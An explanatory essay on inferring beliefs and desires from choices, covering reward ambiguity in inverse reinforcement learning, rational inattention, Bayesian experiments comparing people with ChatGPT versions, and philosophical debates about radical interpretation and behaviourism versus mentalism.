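The new rewards give him a discounted payment that depends on the state he moves to, and take the same payment back the following month. If he starts in state s₀ and then passes through s₁ and s₂, the additions are

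−h(s₀) + βh(s₁) − βh(s₁) + β²h(s₂) − β²h(s₂) + …

Everything cancels except −h(s₀). He can't change the state he starts in, so every plan's total changes by the same amount and he makes the same choices. According to a theorem that Kang traces to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar's 2002 work, no other rewards fit the same behaviour, given the same beliefs and discount factor.

For example, suppose β is 0.9, and the manager thinks a sound engine has a 0.2 chance of being worn next month. A worn engine stays worn, and a replacement will be sound next month. Replacing an engine costs 10, and running a worn one costs 3 a month. We construct a rival by setting *h* to −10 for a worn engine and 0 for a sound one.

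| Reward this month | Manager | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a sound engine | 0 | −1.8 |
| Replace a sound engine | −10 | −10 |
| Keep a worn engine | −3 | −2 |
| Replace a worn engine | −10 | 0 |

The rival spreads the cost of an engine over its life, as an accountant would. He counts a cost of 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 for wear in every month that a sound engine runs, and nothing when he replaces the engine.

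### When engines wear out faster

The next table shows what each option for a worn engine is worth to each man, assuming he chooses as well as possible afterwards. It leaves out the unseen influences to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Chance that a sound engine wears out | Manager replaces | Manager keeps | Rival replaces | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −23.7 | −24.4 | −13.7 | −14.4 |
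| 0.5 | −32.1 | −30.0 | −11.2 | −12.1 |

The two sets of rewards are equivalent only at the old rate of wear, where both men prefer replacing by the same amount. If the company switches to engines that wear out faster, the manager stops replacing them, because a new engine no longer lasts long enough to justify paying 10. The rival keeps replacing them, because his rewards still include only 1.8 a month for wear, and matching the manager at the new rate would take 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5.

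Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated four-legged "ant". One method had taught the ant to walk using a learned reward that also reflected how its body moved. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, the ant couldn't walk at all. Another method tried to separate the reward from the part that *h* represents, and with the resulting reward the ant learned a new way to crawl. Kang shows that this separation is guaranteed only under strict conditions. For instance, the reward must depend only on the state, not on the action, so the guarantee doesn't cover a manager who has to pay for a replacement.

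Some predictions hold even though we can't tell the manager from his rival. Suppose the government offers a grant worth 1 for every month that a worn engine stays in service. The grant adds the same amount to both men's rewards and doesn't change the rate of wear, so the *h* terms still cancel, and both men stop replacing worn engines. Rawat and Rust cite several results of this kind. An economist can therefore sometimes predict the effect of a policy without knowing what people want, but has to check that the prediction is the same for every set of rewards that fits the observed behaviour.

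### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Economists usually fill in the manager's beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's probabilities match the true ones. If records show that a fifth of sound engines wear out each month, the observer assumes that the manager believes this too. This replaces four of the nine unknowns with numbers the observer can measure, but Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption.

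Assuming that someone's beliefs are true can make us exaggerate a desire. Suppose half of the engines in good condition wear out each month, but the manager thinks only a fifth do, so he replaces worn engines. An observer who assumes the manager knows the true rate will conclude that running a worn engine costs him at least 3.8 a month, because otherwise replacement wouldn't be worthwhile. It really costs him 3. The observer would also expect him to ignore a report on how quickly engines wear out, when reading it would make him stop replacing them.

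We can sometimes do without the assumption. In 2021, Yonghong An and colleagues showed how to recover both preferences and mistaken beliefs from choices, as Kristensen and Zhu (2026) describe in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*. The method needs enough variation in people's choices and an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that something affects one part of the explanation but not another. For example, we might assume that a bus's route affects how soon the manager expects its engine to wear out, but not what a new engine costs him. Tsakas's bets on a drug involve the same kind of trade.

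### A known cost or a second depot

Even if the manager's beliefs are correct, we still have to rule out the rival. One way is to find an action in each state whose reward we know. Suppose we have seen the invoices and are sure that replacing an engine costs the manager 10, whether the old one is sound or worn. Then *h* must leave both of these rewards unchanged:

0.9 × h(sound) − h(sound) = 0

0.9 × h(sound) − h(worn) = 0

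The first equation makes h(sound) zero, and the second then makes h(worn) zero. No alternative remains, and we can work out the other two rewards from the frequencies.

Kang says that assuming a value for one action, such as replacing an engine, doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption is far from innocuous. Any value assumed for replacing an engine will fit the record if it is paired with suitable values for keeping it, so an observer can't detect a mistaken assumption from the record. But an observer who wrongly assumed that replacing a worn engine was free would infer the wrong values for keeping it, and would then make wrong predictions about what happens when engines wear out faster.

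The assumption is easier to accept when one option is to leave. Rawat and Rust discuss a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction online and decide after each episode whether to go on. The researchers set the reward for stopping at 0, which let them separate how much readers valued the next episode from how much they valued being able to continue the story. A reward of 0 seems reasonable for most readers, though someone who has abandoned a story may keep wondering how it ended.

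Another solution is to watch the same person in different conditions. In 2021 Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to identify rewards, apart from a constant, if the chances of moving between states differ sufficiently between them. Suppose the manager also runs a second depot, where sound engines have a 0.5 chance of wearing out. A rival now needs a single set of rewards that matches the manager's behaviour at both depots. We can construct it using *h* at the first depot and another pair of numbers, *g*, at the second, provided they give the same result for every action:

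| Action | First depot | Second depot |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a sound engine | −0.1h(sound) | −0.1g(sound) |
| Keep a worn engine | −0.1h(worn) | −0.1g(worn) |
| Keep a sound engine | 0.18h(worn) − 0.28h(sound) | 0.45g(worn) − 0.55g(sound) |

The first two rows show that *g* and *h* must be equal. The third row then requires 0.27h(sound) to equal 0.27h(worn), so *h* must have the same value in both states. We can therefore only add the same constant to every reward, which is harmless.

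If engines wore out at the same rate in both depots, we would learn nothing from the second. As in Drèze's method, we learn from differences in the probabilities. We also have to assume that the manager has noticed the difference and wants the same things at both depots. If he thought that engines wore out at the same rate everywhere, he would behave the same way at both depots, and we would draw the wrong conclusion.

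### Acting without knowing the reward

Often we have only one record of behaviour and no known cost. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object to the common practice of picking any reward that fits the record and treating it as the true one. They propose considering every reward that fits and choosing the action whose worst possible loss across them is smallest.

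Suppose an assistant has to set a permanent rule for worn engines after the company has switched to the faster-wearing kind. She knows only that her employer has either the manager's rewards or the rival's. If he has the manager's rewards, always replacing worn engines will leave him 7.9 worse off than the best rule would, and if he has the rival's, always keeping them will leave him 8.8 worse off. Replacing is therefore the safer rule. The 7.9 also measures how much the record leaves unknown for this purpose. At the old rate of wear, the same record would have been enough, because both men would want the same rule.

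More data of the same kind wouldn't reduce this loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in one common approach, recording ten times as many sequences would cut the squared error in the estimated reward to about a tenth. But their measure of error gives little weight to differences that hardly affect behaviour, and the difference between the manager and his rival doesn't affect behaviour at all.

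### Rangers and poachers

When two people respond to each other, each is part of the other's environment, so an observer who is also a player can deliberately change the environment of the person being observed. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) applies this to rangers who want to know what a poacher wants. Suppose the rangers patrol a forest on half of all days, chosen at random. The poacher can go to the forest or stay at home, and staying at home is worth 0 to him.

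| | Forest without patrol | Forest with patrol | Average if rangers patrol 50% of days | Average if they patrol 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poacher who fears arrest | 10 | −4 | 3 | −2.6 |
| Poacher who barely minds it | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 |

The two poachers behave alike as long as the rangers keep to their routine, but increasing the patrols would deter only the first. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, an observer who watches one fixed pair of strategies can be unable to choose well, however long she watches.

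In their solution, the rangers vary their patrols and choose the ones that should reveal most about the poacher. The loss from not knowing his rewards then shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many would about halve it. They also show that no method can improve on that rate in the hardest games. But they assume that the poacher knows how often the rangers patrol. If he hadn't heard about the extra patrols, he would keep coming, and the rangers might wrongly conclude that he didn't mind being caught.

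### People who don't look closely

A person may also choose without finding out everything about the options, because looking takes time. Kristensen and Zhu study a model of *rational inattention*, in which people decide how much information is worth its cost. The probability that someone chooses option *j* is then

P(j) = P₀(j) × e^(v(j)/λ) / Σ P₀(k) × e^(v(k)/λ)

where v(j) is what the option is really worth to her, λ is how costly information is, and the sum is over all the options. P₀(j) is how likely she is to choose *j* on average over everything she thought the options might be worth. It therefore depends on what she expected before she looked.

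Suppose two savings accounts are worth the same to a woman, but what she has heard about them makes P₀ 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. She will choose the first 80% of the time. An observer who assumed that she knew all about both accounts would mistake her expectations for a preference, and infer that she liked the first one better by log 4, or about 1.4, on the usual scale.

Kristensen and Zhu show that an observer can learn a good deal from choices without knowing what people expected, even if those expectations were wrong. If the observable features of the options vary enough, and people with the same observable features don't differ in hidden ways, the observer can identify both preferences and expectations. If people do differ in hidden ways, the observer can still identify how the observable features affect preferences, but identifying expectations requires the further assumption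 that they are not too far from the truth.

### Tennis players who want to win

Most of these methods start from beliefs and infer desires. When we are confident about what someone wants, we can instead infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust mention a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, who choose a direction for each serve. The researchers assumed that a player gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the rewards fixed, the directions he chooses at different scores are evidence of how he thinks each direction affects his chance of winning.

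Inferring a player's beliefs from his serves also requires assuming that those beliefs follow a fairly simple pattern, since he might have a separate opinion about each of the many combinations of score and direction. The assumption that he wants to win is about as safe as an assumption about desires can be. Still, a player who avoided one kind of serve to protect a sore shoulder would seem to have a low opinion of that serve.

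### Guessing the cage

Experimenters can make a participant's goal even clearer by paying for correct answers. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed four experiments with 382 people and gave the same tasks to several versions of ChatGPT. The experimenters filled two bingo cages with different mixtures of two kinds of balls and chose one cage at random. They drew some balls from it, putting each one back before drawing the next, and showed participants the sample without saying which cage it came from. In two of the experiments, with 257 and 79 students, participants had to say which cage was more likely. The 79 students, at the University of Wisconsin, earned $20 for each correct answer in three randomly chosen rounds.

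For example, suppose cage A contains four red balls and two blue ones, cage B contains three of each, and the die gives cage A a 1/3 chance. Bayes' rule gives the correct probability by taking both the die and the sample into account. Someone who ignored the die would reach a different probability.

| Red balls in a sample of six | Correct probability of cage A | Probability if we ignore the die |
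|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

A participant who wants the money and picks cage A after seeing four red balls probably thinks the balls are more likely to have come from A than from B, so she may be ignoring the die. Mu and colleagues use many such choices to estimate how likely people think each cage is, assuming that people choose less consistently when the two cages seem closer to equally likely.

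Mu and colleagues found that Bayes' rule was the best single description of people's choices, although many people gave the sample too much or too little weight. They also calculated each participant's *efficiency*, which is their chance of picking the right cage divided by the best possible chance. People averaged above 96%. In the Wisconsin task, GPT-3.5 was 12.1% less efficient than people, GPT-4 was about as efficient, and GPT-4o was 1% more efficient.

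The inference is less secure for ChatGPT than for the students, because we can't assume that a program wants the right answer the way a student wants $20. Its written answers helped show where its reasoning went wrong. GPT-3.5 often left the die out, while GPT-4 usually named the right rule and then made mistakes in the algebra. Either error could lead to the wrong cage, so it would have been hard to tell them apart from the choices alone.

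### A walk past the food trucks

We rarely know what someone wants or believes, yet we often form an opinion about both after watching him briefly. In 2017 the psychologist Chris Baker and colleagues published experiments on how people do this. Participants watched animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spaces, one hidden behind a building. In one animation the student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one.

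A man walks past a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, sees a Lebanese truck and turns back. Most people infer that he wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building. He never goes near a Mexican truck, but the other explanations fit badly. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at the first truck, and if he had been hoping for Lebanese food, he wouldn't have turned back. Baker and colleagues found that participants' ratings of his desires and beliefs were similar to those of a computer model based on the assumption that he planned sensibly and learned from what he saw.

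His path doesn't show how much he wanted Mexican food or how likely he thought he was to find it. Suppose Korean food is worth 5 to him and the detour takes 1 away from the value of whatever he eats. If Mexican food is worth 9, he will walk around the building as long as he thinks the chance of finding the truck is more than 1/4. If it is worth only 7, he has to think the chance is more than 1/2. A hopeful student with a mild preference and a doubtful one with a strong preference would take the same walk.

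As with the woman who stopped for a donut, people's agreement with the model shows only that they share its assumptions, such as that the student would rather not walk further than necessary and can't see through buildings. The student is an animated character, so he has no real beliefs or desires to compare people's judgments with.

### Asking people what they expect

The main alternative is to ask people for their probabilities, as Manski proposed. If the bus manager tells us that he thinks a fifth of sound engines wear out each month, we won't conclude that worn engines cost him 3.8. His answers can replace the assumption of rational expectations, but they don't rule out the rival, who shares his beliefs. We would still need a known cost or a second depot to do that.

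Economists have long objected that what people say can be misleading. Someone who has never thought about a question may give the first number that occurs to her, and nothing happens to her if it is wrong. Experimenters can deal with this by paying for accuracy. In the two smaller bingo-cage experiments, participants reported a probability for cage A instead of picking a cage. In the usual version of the payment scheme, the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is above the participant's report, she gets a lottery with that chance of winning a prize. Otherwise, she wins the prize if the balls came from cage A. Suppose she believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.5. If the draw is 0.6, she gets a 0.6 chance of the prize, when she would rather have bet on the cage. If she reports too high a number, she may have to bet on the cage when she would rather have had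 the lottery, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

This works for bingo cages because the prize is worth the same to her whichever cage was used. It would fail for Mr Smith, who might value a prize less if his wife died. It is also impossible to pay people for accurate answers about situations that never happen, which economists often want.

Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, suggest using such answers without taking them at face value. Suppose we ask two job-seekers how likely they would be to accept various jobs. One says 90% for every job, and the other says 90% if the pay is high and 10% otherwise. Both may exaggerate how willing they are to work, but the second clearly cares more about pay. We can use the answers to group similar people, and then compare what the people in each group actually do. In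 this case people are predicting their own choices, so their answers already combine beliefs with desires.

Méango and colleagues compared people's predictions with their later behaviour using the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey. In 2016 the survey asked some people under 65 how likely they would be to be working in two years if their health was good, and if it was poor. In 2018 it recorded their actual health and whether they were working. Their predictions implied that poor health would make them about 24 percentage points more likely to be out of work. Estimates based on their actual behaviour were smaller, and hardly changed when the researchers used the predictions to group similar people. So people seem to have overestimated the effect of poor health on whether they would work. But this conclusion depends on the predictions having captured the hidden differences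 between people that affect both their health and their decision to work. If some people were more worn out by their jobs than their answers showed, the comparison could be misleading.

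## Do beliefs and desires go beyond what choices fix?

The umbrella man expects rain and his rival expects sun, but they would make all the same bets. So far we have assumed that their disagreement is real, though an observer can't see it. That assumption may be wrong. If beliefs and desires are only a way of summarising choices, then the probabilities 0.7 and 0.4 are two summaries of the same behaviour, and it makes no sense to ask which is correct. Economists have argued about this for decades. Philosophers have approached it by asking whether someone who knew every physical fact about a person could work out what she believes.

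### An interpreter who knows only the physical facts

*Radical interpretation* is the task of working out what someone believes, wants and means without prior information about her mind or language. In the version that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson examine, an ideal reasoner knows every physical fact about a woman called Karla, including how she would move in any situation, and has some general principles about what minds are like. If only one account of Karla's beliefs and desires is compatible with the principles and the physical facts, then the physical facts settle what she believes and wants. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson call philosophers who argue this way *interpretationists*. The reasoner is imaginary, and the question is what makes it true that Karla expects rain, not how anyone would find out.

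In 1974 David Lewis based his version on things everyone knows about minds, such as that injuries usually cause pain and that pain makes people avoid what hurt them. He thought these platitudes define mental states by their usual causes and effects, so Karla is in pain if she is in whatever state has those causes and effects. He thought decision theory had already stated the platitudes about belief and desire precisely, and called it "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". His interpreter therefore looks for probabilities and utilities according to which Karla maximises expected utility, and uses Bolker's theorem to derive them from her preferences.

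The interpreter also follows a *principle of charity*, which for Lewis means crediting Karla with beliefs that are reasonable given her evidence. For example, once she has seen dark clouds, her probability for rain should equal the probability she previously gave to rain given dark clouds. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that the interpreter must already know some of Karla's beliefs to apply this principle. He knows what light reached her eyes, but not what she took herself to have seen or what she thought dark clouds meant. Decision theory therefore has to provide the first beliefs he attributes to her.

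### Davidson's untranslated sentences

Donald Davidson wanted to work out what Karla's words mean as well. His interpreter doesn't know her language, so he offers her pairs of sentences and observes which she would rather have true. He first looks for an expression that means "not both", because logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" using only that expression. For instance, "not both X and X" means "not X". Davidson argued that the interpreter could identify this expression from Karla's choices. Once the interpreter knows how her sentences combine, he can apply Bolker's theorem to her ranking of them and calculate which ones she thinks are true. He uses Davidson's principle of charity only after that, translating her words so that as many as possible of the sentences she thinks are true really are true.

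Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find even the first step puzzling, since Karla might choose a sentence because she wants it to be true or because she thinks it is. They set this problem aside and argue that the method fails anyway, because Bolker's theorem allows many probability functions to fit the same preferences. We can show this with the picnicker, whose rival has the same preferences but expects sun. Suppose Karla shares those preferences and holds a sentence true when she gives it a probability above 0.65.

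| Karla's sentence | Probability on the picnicker's numbers | Probability on the rival's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The one that means "It won't be sunny" | 0.7, so she holds it true | 0.52, so she doesn't |
| The one that means "It won't rain" | 0.6, so she doesn't | 0.72, so she holds it true |

The interpreter doesn't know these meanings yet. He will try to translate the first sentence as something true if he uses the picnicker's numbers, and the second if he uses the rival's. He may end up with two different translations of Karla's language, and nothing in her choices would favour either.

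The cut-off of 0.65 is also a guess, and there may be no fixed cut-off. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that people with a lottery ticket often won't accept that it will lose, even though they think it's extremely likely to. But the same people may readily accept that they won't buy a holiday home next year.

### Too weak, too strong or out of reach

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson pose what they call a trilemma. They argue that every existing theorem has at least one of three faults: it leaves Karla's beliefs open, it doesn't apply to ordinary people, or it requires information the interpreter couldn't have.

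Jeffrey's theory doesn't fully determine a person's beliefs from her preferences, as the picnicker example shows. Savage's theory does, but only if her preferences meet much stronger conditions. For example, she must have preferences between constant acts, which have the same outcome whatever happens. Gaifman and Liu reduced the number of constant acts needed to two, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that two are still too many. Suppose Karla thinks there is a small chance that a meteorite will soon kill everyone. Each constant act must have the same outcome if the meteorite strikes as it does if humanity survives for another 200,000 years, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that any act could. Their doubt seems hasty, because Karla could have a good dinner tonight in either case. But the dinner would also have to be worth the same to her in both cases, and the interpreter can't assume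 this without knowing something about her desires.

If having beliefs requires meeting these strong conditions, then people who choose as Allais described have no beliefs at all. An interpretationist might therefore prefer a theory that fits real people, such as *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that this theory derives only *decision weights*, which measure how much each outcome counts in a person's choice. If rain has a weight of 0.6 for Karla, she may think its probability is 0.6, or she may think it is 0.7 and give it less weight than she should. The theory also assumes that people simplify a gamble before they choose, and their choices don't show how.

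Other theorems identify Karla's beliefs by using more information. Joyce uses a ranking of how confident she is in different propositions, which her choices can't supply. Bradley uses her preferences between conditionals, some of which her choices could reveal. But Davidson's interpreter can use "not both" to find only *truth-functional* expressions, whose truth depends only on the truth of their parts, and Bradley's "if" isn't one of them. The interpreter would have to understand "if" to discover Karla's beliefs, and would have to know her beliefs to translate it.

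Savage's theory also requires hidden information about what Karla thinks. The interpreter has to divide the possibilities into states that she believes she can't influence, and describe her acts as she sees them.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think a future theorem is unlikely to succeed, because its conditions would have to be weak enough for everyone with a mind to meet them and strong enough to leave only one interpretation. They don't claim to have proved that none could. Their view seems right if the interpreter starts from choices alone. But Lewis's platitudes cover more than choice, and the picnicker's preferences leave only the scale and one number undetermined. If the interpreter could identify surprise by its causes and effects, as Lewis hoped to identify pain, he might learn from Karla's reactions whether she had expected sun. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that he could discover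 any belief this way without already knowing others, but they argue for this in much less detail than for their claims about the theorems.

### Accepting the ambiguity or narrowing it

An interpretationist can reply that Karla has no definite opinion beyond what her choices settle. Davidson suggested that the differences between acceptable interpretations are harmless, like the difference between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. But the picnicker and her rival differ in more than scale, because they disagree about whether sun is more likely than rain.

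Lewis was willing to leave much less open. He expected an interpretation to leave a person's beliefs and desires indefinite only where they really are indefinite, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. If anything else remained open, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles of interpretation.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that Karla may well have a definite opinion, in which case an account that leaves it open must be missing something. But they assume that there is a fact about what she believes. They set aside philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who on their reading thinks that we project beliefs onto a physical system when we treat it as having a mind. Their argument therefore doesn't settle whether the umbrella man and his rival really differ. It does show that anyone who thinks they do can't explain the difference using these theorems and choices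 alone.

Another reply is to add principles about what it is reasonable to believe and want. In 2016, the philosopher Robert Williams showed why we might need them by describing *bubble interpretations*, on which a person doesn't care about anything outside her immediate surroundings and thinks events out there are very unlikely. Suppose Karla posts a birthday card to her sister. On a bubble interpretation, she wants the card to drop into the postbox and doesn't care whether it arrives. Williams later proposed that we should choose the interpretation that makes a person most responsive to reasons. This would favour the interpretation on which Karla wants her sister to get the card. It would probably also rule out the rival interpretation of the umbrella man, because there is little reason to care so much more about everything that happens in the rain.

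Hattiangadi has argued that Williams's proposal still leaves open what people believe and desire. For example, Mr Smith's bets fit two interpretations. He might think his wife has an even chance of surviving and that he would enjoy money half as much without her, or he might think she has a 2/3 chance and that he would enjoy it just as much. Either would be reasonable for a husband. The proposal could also go wrong with unreasonable people. If a man has an irrational horror of rain, the interpretation of his bets that makes him most reasonable might be that he has heard a bad forecast.

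It may also matter who decides what is reasonable. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that three charitable interpreters with different beliefs, desires and evidence would interpret Karla differently. An interpretationist can answer that charity should follow objective standards, but those standards would then have to be precise enough for an interpreter to choose between 1/2 and 2/3.

Lewis also held that some properties are more natural than others and that our words tend to refer to the natural ones, a principle he used to answer a puzzle about meaning. For example, "green" means green, not "green until 2050 and blue afterwards". Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that the principle won't help with degrees of belief, since giving sun a probability of 0.3 is no more or less natural than giving it a probability of 0.48.

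### Beliefs that don't obey the laws of probability

All these arguments assume that Karla's beliefs are probabilities. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), Lyle Zynda pointed out that preferences don't establish even that, because they also fit other belief functions combined with other rules. The table shows three ways to describe the umbrella man. The 9p + 1 scale mentioned earlier is Zynda's example, and Elliott adds the version with powers of 10.

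| Belief function | Rain | Sun | Rule for valuing an act | Taking the umbrella | Leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.7 | 0.3 | Multiply each belief by the utility, then add | 6 | 3 |
| 9p + 1 | 7.3 | 3.7 | Multiply each belief by the utility, subtract the utility, then add | 54 | 27 |
| 10ᵖ | 5.01 | 2.00 | Raise each belief to the power of the utility, then multiply | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

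The three descriptions rank every possible act in the same order. But the beliefs in the second row break the laws of probability, because 7.3 and 3.7 add up to 11, but certainty is 10 on this scale. If the man's preferences fit these beliefs just as well, why should we say his real beliefs are probabilities?

One answer is that only the features common to all of the belief functions are real. Zynda argued that this leaves only a ranking of possibilities by confidence. The man is more confident of rain than of sun, but it means nothing to say how much more.

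Elliott thinks this concedes too much. We normally measure length on a scale where we add the numbers when we join two rods, so rods of 1 metre and 2 metres make one of 3 metres. We could instead record these lengths as 10, 100 and 1,000, and multiply. Adding would then give the wrong answer, but the rods would be just as long as before, and one would still be twice as long as another. Similarly, 7.3 and 3.7 can describe the same beliefs we usually write as 0.7 and 0.3. A belief is a state of the man's mind, not a number, so choosing an unusual scale for it can't make it break the laws of probability.

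This reply doesn't show that the umbrella man and his rival have the same state of mind. On Elliott's test, two descriptions attribute the same state of mind only if we can translate one into the other using one rule for beliefs and one for utilities, where each rule depends only on the number being translated. A walk with the umbrella is worth 6 to the umbrella man in any weather, but to his rival it is worth 10.5 in the rain and 3 in the sun. No such rule can turn 6 into both 10.5 and 3, so the two descriptions attribute different states of mind.

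It isn't always clear whether two descriptions differ only in notation. Suppose someone says that the umbrella man's degrees of belief are 0.49 for rain and 0.09 for sun, but that he is an optimist who takes the square root of his belief in the better outcome before he acts on it. His effective weights are again 0.7 and 0.3, so he makes the same choices. If the square root is just part of how we write down beliefs, this is another change of scale. But if optimism is a separate trait, which he could lose without changing his mind about the weather, the description makes a new claim about him. Elliott takes the second view of theories that include attitudes to risk. On a strictly behaviourist view the question would not arise, because every description that fits the same preferences would mean the same thing.

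### Does preference define belief?

Meacham and Weisberg reject defining belief through preference, whatever scale we use. They argue that anyone who defines belief this way has to connect the probabilities in a theorem with the beliefs in people's heads, and that this connection must be either an empirical claim or a definition.

The claim that beliefs and desires are nothing beyond what choices fix is empirically doubtful. It implies that people maximise expected utility, but they often give in to temptations that they know are bad for them. It also implies that preferences completely determine beliefs, but beliefs are also connected to feelings, memory and perception. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of people who know that cockroaches are harmless but would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. An interpreter who looked only at what they did might conclude that they thought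 cockroaches were dangerous. He could avoid this mistake by attributing a strong dislike of touching cockroaches instead, but their choice alone gives him no reason to prefer that explanation.

If the connection is a definition, no experiment can refute it, but Meacham and Weisberg consider the result uninteresting. We wanted an account of beliefs and desires as people ordinarily talk about them. Mrs Smith wants to know what her husband really thinks of the operation, and a new technical meaning for "belief" wouldn't give her that. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, would rather start with probabilities that we can justify by their closeness to the truth and work towards what a person should prefer.

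Lewis could answer that he never defined belief by preference alone. His definition includes everything that usually causes beliefs and everything they cause, so the fear of cockroaches belongs in it too. This makes his view more plausible, but it also means decision theory covers only part of the definition.

### Behaviourists and mentalists about utility

Economists have a similar disagreement about utility. In 2008 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics". Dietrich and List describe them as holding that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On this view, the umbrella man and his rival are one hypothesis written in two ways. Dietrich and List call this view *behaviourism* and instead defend *mentalism*, which treats preferences and beliefs as real states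 that explain what people do, much as physicists treat electrons as real.

Dietrich and List reply that no science has a permanent list of what counts as evidence. Physicists have learned to detect particles that once seemed purely theoretical, and economists could similarly use what people say or how their bodies react. A theory can also be about more than its evidence, as in archaeology and linguistics. Children learning to talk make some grammatical mistakes but hardly ever make others that we would expect if they learned by trial and error. From this pattern, linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition infer that children have innate mental structures that nobody can observe directly.

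The example supports mentalism in general, but it helps less with the two umbrella men. Linguists attribute hidden structures to children because they can't otherwise explain the pattern of mistakes, but either man's beliefs explain every choice about the umbrella equally well. A mentalist who says the two men differ needs other evidence, such as which forecast each man heard.

Samir Okasha thinks the right reading depends on what we use decision theory for. According to Dietrich and List, he favours mentalism when we want to explain choices, and behaviourism when we want to say how people should choose. The second view is surprising, because people often want advice before they have made up their minds. Mrs Smith could use her own probabilities and utilities to decide about the operation, but if these only summarised her choices, they couldn't guide a choice she hadn't yet made. A behaviourist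 can still advise her to keep her choices consistent.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, favours behaviourism even when we want to explain choices. We normally explain why a woman drank from a mug by saying she wanted some coffee and thought the mug contained some. But the preferences in decision theory concern much more specific outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning on a day when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have a separate state of mind for each of these outcomes, especially when they act without much thought. Thoma therefore prefers to treat the specific preferences as patterns of choice and to infer broader desires from them, such as a liking for coffee. Decision theory can then also cover rats and pigeons, which behave consistently enough for researchers to apply it but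 presumably don't choose the way people do.

Thoma does not deny that people have beliefs and desires. A behaviourist of this kind can agree that the umbrella man expects rain, and deny only that the 0.7 in the theory stands for a state of his mind. But we would still have to infer his expectation from his choices, and those choices would fit an expectation of sun just as well. So calling the numbers summaries doesn't remove the observer's problem, unless belief is nothing more than the summary.

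### Two husbands who choose alike

Suppose there are two Mr Smiths. One thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving and would enjoy money half as much without her. The other thinks his wife has a 2/3 chance and would enjoy money just as much without her. They would make the same bets on their wives' survival, but if their wives asked them the chances, one would answer "a half" and the other "two thirds". This makes it hard to accept the view of a behaviourist who considers only their bets and says that they don't differ in belief.

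The behaviourist can reply that answering a question is also a choice, so the two men don't choose alike in every possible case. This is a good reply, but it gives up the claim that only bets matter. We can also change the example so that the more hopeful husband says "a half" too, because he wants to prepare his wife for bad news. If we gave him enough motives for hiding his opinion, he might say and do exactly what the other man would in every situation. The behaviourist would then have to conclude that he isn't hiding a different opinion.

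A mentalist can say that the husband does have a definite belief, and that it shows in other ways. He may have reached it from a different reading of his wife's scans, and he would be more shocked if she died. The mentalist can also say that he thinks her chances are better than a half, but answers "a half" because he doesn't want to raise her hopes. But an outsider could explain the same answer as honesty. The mentalist has to accept that a person can have a definite belief even if nobody could ever discover it from what he did.

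An interpretationist like Lewis can agree with the mentalist about these two men. If beliefs depend on their causes as well as their effects, men who choose alike may believe different things because they have had different evidence or because different things are going on in their brains. Physicalism allows this, since it implies only that if two worlds were physically identical and contained nothing beyond the physical, each person would have the same beliefs and desires in both.

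Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that decision theory can't rule out two such worlds in which people's beliefs differ, but they don't offer an example. If the two husbands had seen the same scans, felt the same fear and had exactly the same brain processes, it would be much harder to say what made their opinions different.
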